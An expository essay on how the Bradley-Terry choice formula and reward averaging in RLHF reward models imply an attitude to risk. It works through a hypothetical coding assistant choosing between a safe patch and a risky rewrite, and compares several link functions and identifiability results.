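# Functional-form assumptions in learned reward models and the attitudes to risk they encode

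## Comparisons, rewards and attitudes to risk

A reward model is a trained function that scores each output of an AI system. The score, called the reward, is meant to reflect how much people would prefer that output. Developers fit reward models to comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. To turn these choices into rewards, developers use a formula for how often people choose one answer over another, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on ranking items by comparing them in pairs. Further training then raises the average reward of the system's outputs. Decision theory also uses averages to describe how people choose among risky options, and the shape of the scale being averaged determines how much risk a person will accept. A reward scale derived from comparisons with such a formula therefore encodes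 some attitude to risk, whether or not anyone intended it.

### From comparisons to a trained system

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write that reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn the reward from people. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and said which clip showed the better behaviour. They could also call the clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The data excluded pairs they couldn't compare. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

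Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models, the programs that generate text. It has three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to a request and people say which they prefer.
2. Fit a reward model. Developers usually take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the numbers predict the human choices.
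3. Train the policy. The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that score well.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the scale of one such effort, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (The InstructGPT team counted its steps differently. It put first a stage in which the model imitates answers written by people, and it treated the comparisons and the reward model as one step.)

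The third step maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The first term is an average over requests and over the policy's random choice of answer. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

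Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the policy that best meets the objective above takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this means that any policy implies a reward:

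r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Here x is the request, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request, so the last term cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can then fit the policy's probabilities to the comparisons in a single stage, leaving the reward implicit. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning. Standard DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about human choice.

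These methods are now only part of a language model's post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places them alongside imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training covers the rest, which includes tone, style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The Bradley-Terry reward model is still the standard choice for this training, and there is no answer key to correct it against.

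### The Bradley-Terry formula and the link function

Since labelers disagree, with one another and sometimes with themselves, a model of their choices has to predict probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In the other direction, the difference in reward equals the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of preferring A. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitting of a reward model as logistic regression on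 reward differences, a very ordinary piece of statistics with a very large neural network inside it.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the constant can even differ between requests. Doubling every reward, however, turns a predicted 73% into 88%, so the observed frequencies determine the unit of the scale. Because differences add, if people choose B over A 73% of the time and C over B 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they will choose C over A 88% of the time, whereas a ranking alone would imply only that C is better.

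The link function turns a difference in reward into a probability. In Bradley-Terry it is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The main alternative, which statisticians call probit, is older. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that a person who looks at a specimen of handwriting perceives a slightly different degree of excellence each time, and that these impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around a typical value. The person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. In the simplest version, the impressions are independent and have the same scatter for every specimen. The distance between two specimens is then the square root of 2 (about 1.4142) times the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion of choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*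 (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula in much the same way, by assuming that the difference between two perceived scores follows a logistic distribution of scale one, centred on the difference in reward.

The normal and logistic curves give similar predictions in the middle of their range but differ widely at the extremes. For the chain of two 73% preferences, the normal curve predicts 89% and the logistic predicts 88%. For a chain of two 99% preferences, the worst option has about one chance in 10,000 of beating the best under the logistic curve, and about one in 600,000 under the normal curve. Practitioners sometimes modify the curve as well. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

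Thurstone made impressions normally distributed by definition. For a single observer, he defined the scale as whatever spacing of the specimens gives the impressions a normal distribution, and he called it "at best an artificial construct". He thought data could still count against a curve, because a wrong one would give spacings that fail to match from one specimen to the next, and he held that a rectangular distribution fails in this way. He wrote that demonstrating that the normal curve fits best would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement, but he had no such demonstration and settled for close agreement with the data.

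Thurstone's paper appeared in 1927. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in which each item has a positive strength and wins in proportion to its share of the two strengths; the logarithms of those strengths are the rewards in the formula above. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The economist Daniel McFadden, who credits Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce in his recollections for Access Magazine, supplied an economic derivation in the 1970s. In his random utility model, each option has a fixed part and a random part, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The Nobel Prize organisation (2018), in its background paper on his share of the 2000 economics prize, explains that the logistic formula follows if the random parts are independent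 and have a Gumbel distribution. It also describes the best-known objection, which Gérard Debreu raised against Luce in 1960. A new option that closely resembles an existing one should take most of its share from that option, which changes the odds between the existing option and the others, although the axiom holds those odds fixed. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the development from McFadden to DPO.

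Thurstone used randomness in choices mainly to represent one observer's judgment varying between occasions, whereas McFadden later used it to represent tastes varying across a population, each member of which may be quite certain. A 73% preference for one option can arise either way and gives the same reward gap, but the gap indicates how close the two options seem to any one person only in Thurstone's case.

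### Expected utility and aversion to risk

A gamble is an option that leads to different outcomes with stated or estimated probabilities. The idea that one should weigh both how good an outcome is and how likely it is goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which is where *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins its account of how people came to quantify preferences. Expected utility theory makes this idea exact by assigning each outcome a number, its utility, and ranking gambles by the sum of their outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

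John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's preferences work that way if and only if they meet four conditions.

- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking.
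- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when both gambles otherwise lead to the same thing. What the gambles have in common should not affect the choice.

The last condition is the most disputed. In 1953, Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. Comparisons between finished answers provide evidence about the first two conditions at most, since the other two are about gambles. When all four hold, there is a scale, called gamble utility here, whose average value ranks every gamble as the person does.

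A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails pays $50 on average. If a person's gamble utility for money is the square root of the number of dollars, then $100 has a utility of 10, $0 has a utility of 0, and the flip has an average utility of 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so this person would give up the flip for $26. The $25 is the flip's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble.

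Economists call a person risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the average payment. Here the risk aversion arises because the square root is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The first $25 raises utility from 0 to 5, and it takes another $75 to raise it from 5 to 10. If the utility curve were a straight line, the certainty equivalent would be $50 and the person would be risk-neutral. With a convex curve, such as the square of the dollars, it would be about $71 and the person would be risk-seeking, willing to pay more than the average payment for the gamble.

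A risk attitude is always relative to some scale. The cautious person in the example is averse to risk in dollars but neutral towards risk in utility, because they choose by average utility. So knowing that a system maximises average reward is not enough to tell whether it is cautious with money, with patients or with somebody's files. That depends on how reward rises with each of those things.

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

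The square-root, linear and squared utility curves all rank $100 above $40 and $40 above nothing. Three people with these curves would agree on every choice between sure sums of money. But if they had to choose between the coin flip and a sure $40, the person with the square-root curve would take the $40 and the other two would flip the coin.

Choices between sure sums give only ordinal information, so any utilities that keep the sums in the same order fit those choices equally well. Choosing between $40 and the coin flip also depends on whether the step up from $40 to $100 is larger than the step down from $40 to nothing. Comparing those steps requires a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, have different zeros and units, but if today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's on one scale, it was also twice yesterday's on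 the other. The zero and unit of gamble utility can be changed in the same way. Multiplying every utility in the example by 3 and adding 7 leaves the certainty equivalent of the flip at $25, whereas squaring every utility changes it to $50.

Cardinal scales built by different methods can differ. Choices among gambles yield gamble utility, asking people how much better one outcome is than another yields strength of preference, and Bradley-Terry derives a scale from how often people choose each outcome over another. Almost everybody prefers $101 to $100, so a scale based on choice frequencies puts a wide gap between them, even though hardly anyone would call the extra dollar a great improvement. This is one reason to take seriously the advice in *From Approximation to Emergence* that developers should judge a reward model by its predictions, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather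 than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

Policy training averages the reward model's scores over possible outcomes. Suppose that labelers prefer outcome B to outcome A 73% of the time, and outcome C to outcome B 88% of the time. Bradley-Terry then assigns rewards of 0, 1 and 3 to A, B and C. An assistant that ranks actions by average reward will choose an action with equal chances of A and C (average reward 1.5) over one that is certain to produce B (reward 1). The labelers never judged that gamble, only which of two outputs was better. The assistant's preference for it comes from the rewards Bradley-Terry assigned and from averaging them.

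## How the choice formula sets the price of a gamble

A hypothetical coding assistant's work can end in three ways. In outcome A, it rewrites a clumsy program and the new version works. In B, it patches the old version, which also works. In C, the program no longer runs. People who compare the finished results choose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 95.3% of the time. The assistant can make the patch with certainty, or it can attempt the rewrite, which leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. Nobody asked these people how large p should be before the rewrite is worth attempting, but a Bradley-Terry reward model, followed by training that maximises average reward, implies a threshold of 75%.

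### From choice rates to odds

Under Bradley-Terry, reward differences are log-odds, so A's reward is higher than B's by log(0.731/0.269), which is almost exactly 1, and B's is higher than C's by about 3. If C has a reward of 0, then B has 3 and A has 4. Attempting the rewrite has an expected reward of 4p and the patch has a reward of 3, so the two are equally good when p is 0.75.

In general, a policy that maximises average reward is indifferent between a sure B and a gamble on A (with C if it fails) when

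r(B) = p r(A) + (1 − p) r(C)

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = (r(B) − r(C)) / (r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the odds of success. The right side is what the assistant stands to lose by gambling, divided by what it stands to gain. Both the loss and the gain are differences in reward, which Bradley-Terry equates with log-odds of choice. The odds at which the assistant will give up B are therefore the log-odds of choosing B over C divided by the log-odds of choosing A over B. In this example, those odds are 3 to 1.

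Nothing else about the three outcomes enters the calculation. If people choose among three essays or three medical treatments at the same two rates, the odds are again 3 to 1. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses two improvements to show why this is a problem. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases, so Bradley-Terry gives the two improvements about the same reward. For the same possible gain, a policy that maximises average reward will then accept as high a risk of giving the dangerous advice as of leaving the spelling error.

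Researchers adopted the formula for reasons unrelated to gambles. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Christiano and colleagues understood it as a special case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, under which people pick each option with a probability proportional to its value. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well. These are reasons to trust it as a predictor of choices, but policy training needs more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes the tacit assumption that the policy that is best by the learned reward is also best by the true one. If each action has only one possible outcome, ranking the outcomes correctly is enough to satisfy this assumption. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give a case where the ranking is not enough, a choice between an action that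 is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre.

### The same choices under four link functions

Bradley-Terry belongs to a family of models whose general form Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes as P(A over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)), where the link function F is the cumulative distribution of a random quantity symmetric around zero. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets up reward learning for language models in the same way, with the logistic curve as one choice of F.

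For any link function in the family, the odds at which the policy gambles are

F⁻¹(rate for B over C) / F⁻¹(rate for A over B)

where F⁻¹ reads the curve backwards, from a choice rate to a lead in reward. The table applies this to the coding example with four different curves. With a straight line, the choice rate rises in proportion to the lead until it reaches 100%. The Cauchy curve comes from a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Upsets remain fairly common under it even when one option is far ahead, so a rate of 95.3% implies an enormous lead.

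| Link function | Lead of A over B | Lead of B over C | Chance of success needed to give up B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Normal | 0.62 | 1.67 | 0.73 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 1.00 | 3.01 | 0.75 |
| Cauchy | 0.89 | 6.72 | 0.88 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the ratio of the two leads is comparable. All four curves reproduce the 73.1% and the 95.3% exactly, and all four rank A above B above C. They give different rates for how often people would choose A over C, so a third comparison can help to tell them apart. The curves also lead to different attitudes to risk. To attempt the rewrite, an assistant trained with the straight line would accept up to about a one-in-three chance of a broken program, while one trained with the Cauchy curve would accept only about one in nine. If the rewrite has an 80% chance of working, the Cauchy assistant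 makes the patch and the other three attempt the rewrite.

The Cauchy curve can give a cautious threshold or a bold one, depending on the choice rates. Suppose the rates are reversed, so that people choose A over B 95.3% of the time and B over C only 73.1% of the time. The threshold is then 0.34 with the straight line, 0.27 with the normal curve, 0.25 with the logistic and 0.12 with the Cauchy, which is now the boldest of the four. A heavy-tailed curve gives extra weight to whichever step people agree on more. When they agree on both steps equally, the two leads are equal and every link function gives a threshold of one half.

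The choice of curve also matters little when both rates are moderate. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reports that normal and logistic models usually fit almost identically in practice. A study that Cattelan uses as a running example asked 303 students in Vienna at which foreign university they would rather spend a semester. London beat Paris by 186 to 91, with 26 undecided, and Paris beat Stockholm by 203 to 70, with 30 undecided. If the undecided students count half for each side, the rates are 65.7% and 71.9%. Suppose the choice is between a sure place in Paris and a lottery that sends winners to London and losers to Stockholm. The chance of London needed to match Paris is 0.58 with the straight line, 0.59 with both the normal and the logistic curve, and 0.61 with the Cauchy. For comparisons this close, replacing the logistic curve with another would hardly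 change the assistant's behaviour. The study never asked the students about lotteries, however, so the agreement among the curves doesn't show that any of them is right about the students.

### What the reward network can and cannot change

One objection is that the choice formula should not matter, because a reward model is a large neural network and can assign any number to any outcome. It can learn a reward that flattens out as sums of money grow if people are cautious with money, or one that steepens near the top of the quality range if people care more about improvements there.

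The objection is right that Bradley-Terry imposes no curvature on money or quality. Suppose labelers compare $0, $40 and $100, and occasionally misread the amounts. If they choose $100 over $40 90% of the time and $40 over nothing 99% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by 2.2 and 4.6 respectively. A policy that maximises average reward would give up a sure $40 only for at least a 68% chance of $100, worth $68 on average, which makes it risk-averse in dollars. If the two rates were swapped, it would give up the $40 for a 32% chance, worth $32 on average, which is risk-seeking. The network can represent both patterns and anything in between.

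The choice of zero and unit for the reward scale doesn't matter, just as it doesn't for gamble utility, because changing them leaves the ratio of the two leads unchanged. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that a similar result holds in training. When a policy maximises average reward subject to a fixed limit on its distance from the starting model, neither adding a constant for each request nor rescaling all rewards changes the best policy. If developers instead fix the weight β of the KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The policy then moves further from the starting model, but the ranking of gambles by average reward stays the same.

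So only the shape of the link function is imposed, but the flexibility that the objection relies on cannot correct for it. Training uses that flexibility to adjust the rewards until their differences, passed through the logistic curve, match the choice rates as closely as possible. In the coding example, the best match has leads of 1 and 3. A larger network or dataset brings the leads closer to those values, and the threshold closer to 0.75, whatever threshold the people themselves would have set.

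A small calculation suggests that comparing more pairs can fail to expose the mistake or correct the rewards. Suppose that people's choices follow the Cauchy curve and that its scale is also their gamble utility, so that they would want a success rate of 0.88 before attempting the rewrite. They would choose A over C 95.8% of the time. Suppose also that a Bradley-Terry model is fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, to unlimited comparisons spread equally over all three pairs, with all three rewards free to vary. The best fit has leads of 0.92 and 2.71, which give a threshold of 0.75, and it misses each of the three choice rates by only 1.6 percentage points. A developer who checked the model's predictions could easily be satisfied with it, although the assistant would accept about twice the risk of a broken program that these people would.

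No set of three rewards could have fitted those rates exactly, because under Bradley-Terry the log-odds for A over C should equal the sum of the other two, and they don't. Any Bradley-Terry fit is therefore approximate, and the result depends on the fitting method. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a method that converts each rate into log-odds and finds the rewards whose differences come closest to them in total squared distance. It gives a well-defined answer even when Bradley-Terry is false. In the Cauchy example, it gives a threshold of 0.79, which is closer to the people's 0.88 than the maximum-likelihood threshold but still well below it. Kallus warns more generally that a wrong link function can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy trained on them, and he develops methods that don't assume a particular link function.

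Real data are sparser than these examples. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two answers, so nobody observes a rate of 95.3% for a particular pair, and the network has to infer it from similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that standard RLHF relies entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn how strong a preference is. More flexibility can make the problem worse. If the network could treat every pair as a separate case, one answer would have won 100% of the comparisons in each, and nothing in the data would make one lead smaller than another.

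### Averaging as a separate assumption

The Bradley-Terry model describes how often people choose one option over another. It does not include gambles, and by itself it implies no attitude to risk.

Bradley and Terry's original formula uses strengths, and reward models use the logarithms of those strengths. In the coding example, C, B and A have strengths of about 1, 20 and 55, which correspond to rewards of 0, 3 and 4. Both scales predict the same choices between finished results, so comparing those results gives no reason to prefer one scale. However, a policy trained to maximise average strength would need a success rate of only 0.36 to attempt the rewrite. Developers use the logarithms because they are convenient to fit, and averaging them gives the figure of 0.75.

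Taking an average is a substantive choice too. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reviews experiments on how people choose under risk and finds that expected utility theory describes their choices poorly, although no rival theory has won general acceptance. Different people seem to follow different rules, and one person may switch rules between occasions. People who buy both lottery tickets and insurance are a familiar example, since a convex utility curve explains the tickets and a concave one explains the insurance.

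One family of alternatives, which includes the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, keeps the utilities but transforms the probabilities. A simple version raises the chance of doing better than the worst outcome to some power. A power of 1 gives ordinary expected utility. With a power of 2, an assistant with rewards of 0, 3 and 4 attempts the rewrite when p² reaches 0.75, or a success rate of 0.87. This threshold is nearly as high as the one from the Cauchy curve, even though the rewards are still those Bradley-Terry assigned with a logistic link function. An assistant that looked only at the worst possible outcome would attempt the rewrite only if success were certain.

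The choice formula therefore fixes a risk attitude only when the system also maximises average reward. If a system uses rewards only to rank options, for example to pick the best of several finished answers, any increasing link function that preserves the order gives the same result.

### Near-unanimous choices

The link functions differ most where people nearly all agree. The next table again assumes a policy that maximises average reward. The rate for A over B stays at 73.1%, while the rate for B over C rises, as it would if the failed rewrite did more damage. Each entry is the minimum chance of success the assistant needs before it gives up B.

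| Link function | B over C: 95.3% | B over C: 99.9% | B over C: 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Normal | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Cauchy | 0.88 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

The share of people who prefer C falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand between the last two columns. This raises the lead of B over C by about a third under the logistic curve, by about a fifth under the normal curve, and tenfold under the Cauchy curve. Under the straight line the lead hardly changes, because it is already almost at its maximum. Under the logistic curve, an assistant would still accept a 10% risk of an outcome that only one person in ten thousand prefers to the safe alternative.

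Such rare disagreements are hard to measure. A thousand comparisons would contain, on average, one vote for C at the 99.9% rate and 0.1 votes at the 99.99% rate. Small errors in the rate also cause large errors in the reward, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. An error of one percentage point in the choice rate shifts the lead by 0.04 near 50%, but by 0.7 between 99% and 98%.

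Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how far such errors spread. In any model of this family, two choice rates determine a third. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of choosing X over Y are the odds of choosing X over Z multiplied by the odds of choosing Z over Y. In their example, people choose X over Z 99% of the time and Z over Y 2% of the time, and nobody has compared X with Y directly. Two reward models trained on these data both learn a rate of 0.02 for Z over Y, but slightly different rates for X over Z, 0.9999 and 0.9801. The first model's odds for X over Y are 9,999 × 0.0204, or about 204 to 1, a probability of 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995). The second model's odds are about 49 × 0.0204, or 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50. At the original rates of 0.99 and 0.02, the predicted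 probability of choosing X over Y changes more than 20 times as fast as the rate for X over Z.

They also prove that the problem extends beyond Bradley-Terry. Any smooth, symmetric curve that keeps rising towards 100% without reaching it can be made arbitrarily sensitive by choosing rates close enough to 0% or 100%. The straight line is exempt only because it reaches 100% at a finite lead.

Because trained language models are not preference models, Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the effect occurs in practice. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the examples comparing them, and the rate at which the second was preferred to the third varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. No examples compared the first with the third. When the trained models were asked about that missing pair,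 their preference swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some of the large swings occurred where the theory does not predict them, which the researchers tentatively attributed to existing biases in the model and optimisation difficulties. The experiment is therefore good evidence that preferences trained this way can be unstable, but weaker evidence that the formula correctly predicts where the instability occurs.

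Their analysis is about predicted choices, but the same errors also affect gambles, where they are harder to notice. Replacing the 95.3% for B over C with the two rates from their example, 0.9801 and 0.9999, gives B leads over C of 3.9 and 9.2. The success rate needed for the rewrite rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so the accepted risk of a broken program falls from one in five to one in ten. Yet the predictions for A over C are 99.3% and 99.996%, so testing the reward models on held-out comparisons of A and C would show almost no difference between them.

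How developers allow for careless answers also matters a great deal at this end of the curve. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which means that no choice rate can exceed 95%, so no finite lead accounts for the 95.3% in the coding example. If raters answer at random 5% of the time instead, the threshold for the rewrite is 0.78. When an option wins every comparison, as Cattelan notes of players who win all their matches, both Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry estimate an infinite lead. Statisticians get a finite estimate by adding a penalty for extreme values, so the size of the lead depends partly on the penalty.

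Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either represent near-unanimous preferences faithfully and accept unstable predictions, or weaken those preferences to gain stability. Instability may be acceptable for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow field. Collecting rankings of three or more options at a time reduces the instability but costs more. Weakening the preferences also lowers the success rate needed to justify risking a disaster. If developers treated every rate above 99% as 99%, the coding assistant would attempt the rewrite at a success rate of 82%, even if failure destroyed the program and every backup of it.

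## What comparisons can and cannot reveal

The four link functions in the coding example fit the same two choice rates but lead to different conclusions about when the rewrite is worth attempting. With enough comparisons of the right kind, a developer can work out the right curve from people's choices instead of assuming one. This gives a scale that explains how often people choose one finished result over another. To use that scale for gambles, the developer must also assume that choice rates measure how much better one result is than another, and that people weigh gambles by the same measure.

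### Checking the link function

The simplest check is a third comparison. People choose A (the working rewrite) over B (the patch) 73.1% of the time, and B over C (the broken program) 95.3% of the time. Because reward differences add, each link function can use these two rates to predict how often people choose A over C. The logistic curve gives 98.2%, the normal 98.9% and the Cauchy 95.8%. The straight line gives 118%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the straight line implies that nobody ever chooses C over A, and a single such choice would refute it.

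In a thousand comparisons of A with C, C should get about 18 votes under the logistic curve, 42 under the Cauchy and 11 under the normal. A few hundred comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish the logistic from the Cauchy, but distinguishing the logistic from the normal would take a couple of thousand. Developers would also need accurate figures for the first two rates, because the predictions are extrapolated from them.

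Testing curves one at a time leaves open whether any curve would fit. Gérard Debreu, the economist who objected to Luce's axiom, took up that question in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). His central condition is that, for any four options a, b, c and d, if people choose a over b at least as often as c over d, they must also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. If the letters stand for the options' rewards, the same rule follows from arithmetic, because if a − b is at least as large as c − d, then a − c is at least as large as b − d. Debreu also required that the two rates for any pair add up to 100%, and that the options leave no gaps. For example, if one option is chosen over a given rival 60% of the time and another is chosen over that rival 80% of the time, some third option must be chosen over it 70% of the time.

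When these conditions hold, there is a scale on which a wider gap between two options always goes with a higher choice rate, and the scale is fixed except for its zero and unit. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, calls this a strong utility representation. The scale can be constructed without assuming a link function, which is then whatever curve relates the gaps to the observed choice rates.

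Debreu's condition is a weak test for three outcomes. It requires only that people choose A over C at least as often as they choose B over C, which is 95.3% of the time. If they choose A over C 97% of the time, different increasing curves can fit all three rates. Depending on the curve, B's lead over C could be slightly larger than A's lead over B, three times as large, or fifty times as large. The success rate needed to justify the rewrite could therefore be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

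Comparing more outcomes narrows the range. Suppose developers could produce a series of gradually better programs, starting from C, and people chose each program over the one before it 60% of the time. Equal choice rates mean equal steps in reward under any link function, so counting the steps from C to B and from B to A measures the ratio of B's lead over C to A's lead over B. The table gives the counts that each link function implies, along with its prediction for A over C.

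| Link function | A over C | Steps from C to B | Steps from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 98.9% | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 98.2% | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Cauchy | 95.8% | 20.7 | 2.7 |

If developers counted about seven steps from C to B, they could conclude that the rewrite needs a success rate of about 0.75, or 0.88 if they counted about 21. But the method requires many comparisons. Even a thousand per step would leave the size of each step uncertain by about 16%, although these errors partly cancel over the whole series.

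Kallus proves a theorem of the same kind for preference training. Suppose that two reward models fit all the choice rates perfectly, each with its own link function. The reward differences in one model must then be an increasing function, m, of the differences in the other. Three answers to the same request restrict what m can be. If the first answer leads the second by u and the second leads the third by v, then the first leads the third by u + v. The same must hold after applying m, so

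m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

Squaring fails this test because it turns leads of 1 and 3 into 1 and 9, which add up to 10, but turns the combined lead of 4 into 16. The test is Cauchy's functional equation, and the only increasing functions that satisfy it multiply by a constant. The two reward models can therefore differ only in their unit, which is the same for every request, and in their zero point, which may vary between requests. Neither difference changes the odds at which a policy that chooses by average reward will gamble.

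The theorem assumes that a request has at least three possible answers and that all three pairs can appear in the data. It also assumes that lead sizes vary continuously across the dataset, because the proof builds large leads out of many small ones, much as the series of programs does. With only two answers per request, it follows only that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the lead.

Kallus, who later designs training methods around this result, also assumes that a single link function holds for every request. This means the random part of people's judgments must not depend on what they are judging. If people judge spelling more consistently than code, the same difference in reward will produce different choice rates in the two cases. The assumption is important because a dataset that only compares responses to the same request has no other common unit for reward across requests.

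Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the third comparison hard to use. The labels for A, B and C might record that A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, which is possible under every curve. To estimate a rate, a developer has to pool pairs with similar predicted leads, and those predictions come from the reward model under test. If people choose the favourite in 96% of the pooled comparisons when the model predicts 98%, either the link function or the network's estimates of the leads may be wrong. InstructGPT's rankings do contain triples, but a single ranking gives only an order, not how often people would repeat it. Relabelling one triple several hundred times would show whether the link function fits that triple, but the developer could have used those comparisons to label new answers.

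When researchers collect repeated choices, the results sometimes count against the whole family of link functions. Suppose readers are evenly divided between two essays, F and G, written in very different styles, and someone corrects one typing error in F. Perhaps 99% of readers prefer the corrected F to the original. Debreu's condition then requires at least 99% of them to prefer the corrected F to G, which is hard to believe, since one typing error is unlikely to change the mind of anyone who prefers G's style. The example violates strong transitivity, the rule that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes violations of this rule as a robust class of empirical phenomena. It keeps a weaker rule, moderate transitivity, which requires x to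 beat z only as often as the lower of the two rates. In its model, the choice rate depends on the difference in utility divided by a measure of how different the options are. A trivial improvement can then win almost every comparison with the original, because the two options are otherwise identical and easy to compare.

### What order alone leaves out

So far, the information about how much better one answer is than another has come from people's inconsistency. Whitfill and Slocum consider the case without it, in which each record correctly shows which of two answers to the same request is better. They prove that no algorithm can always use such records to find the language model that the developer would most prefer overall, however many records there are.

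The proof needs only two requests and two models. The first model gives the better answer to request 1, the second gives the better answer to request 2, and they are identical on everything else. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about request 1 and the other about request 2. The first developer therefore prefers the first model overall, and the second developer prefers the second model. Because they agree about every pair of answers, they would produce exactly the same dataset. The algorithm would then select the same model for both, and one of them would get the model they like less.

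Choosing a model is a kind of gamble, since the developer doesn't know which requests will come in. Whitfill and Slocum formalize this by treating each request as a state of the world and the model as an act that determines what happens in each state. If the developer's preferences over models meet the four conditions of expected utility theory, the developer ranks models by adding up the rewards of their answers, each weighted by the probability that the model gives that answer. The conditions determine those rewards up to the choice of one unit for all requests and a separate zero point for each.

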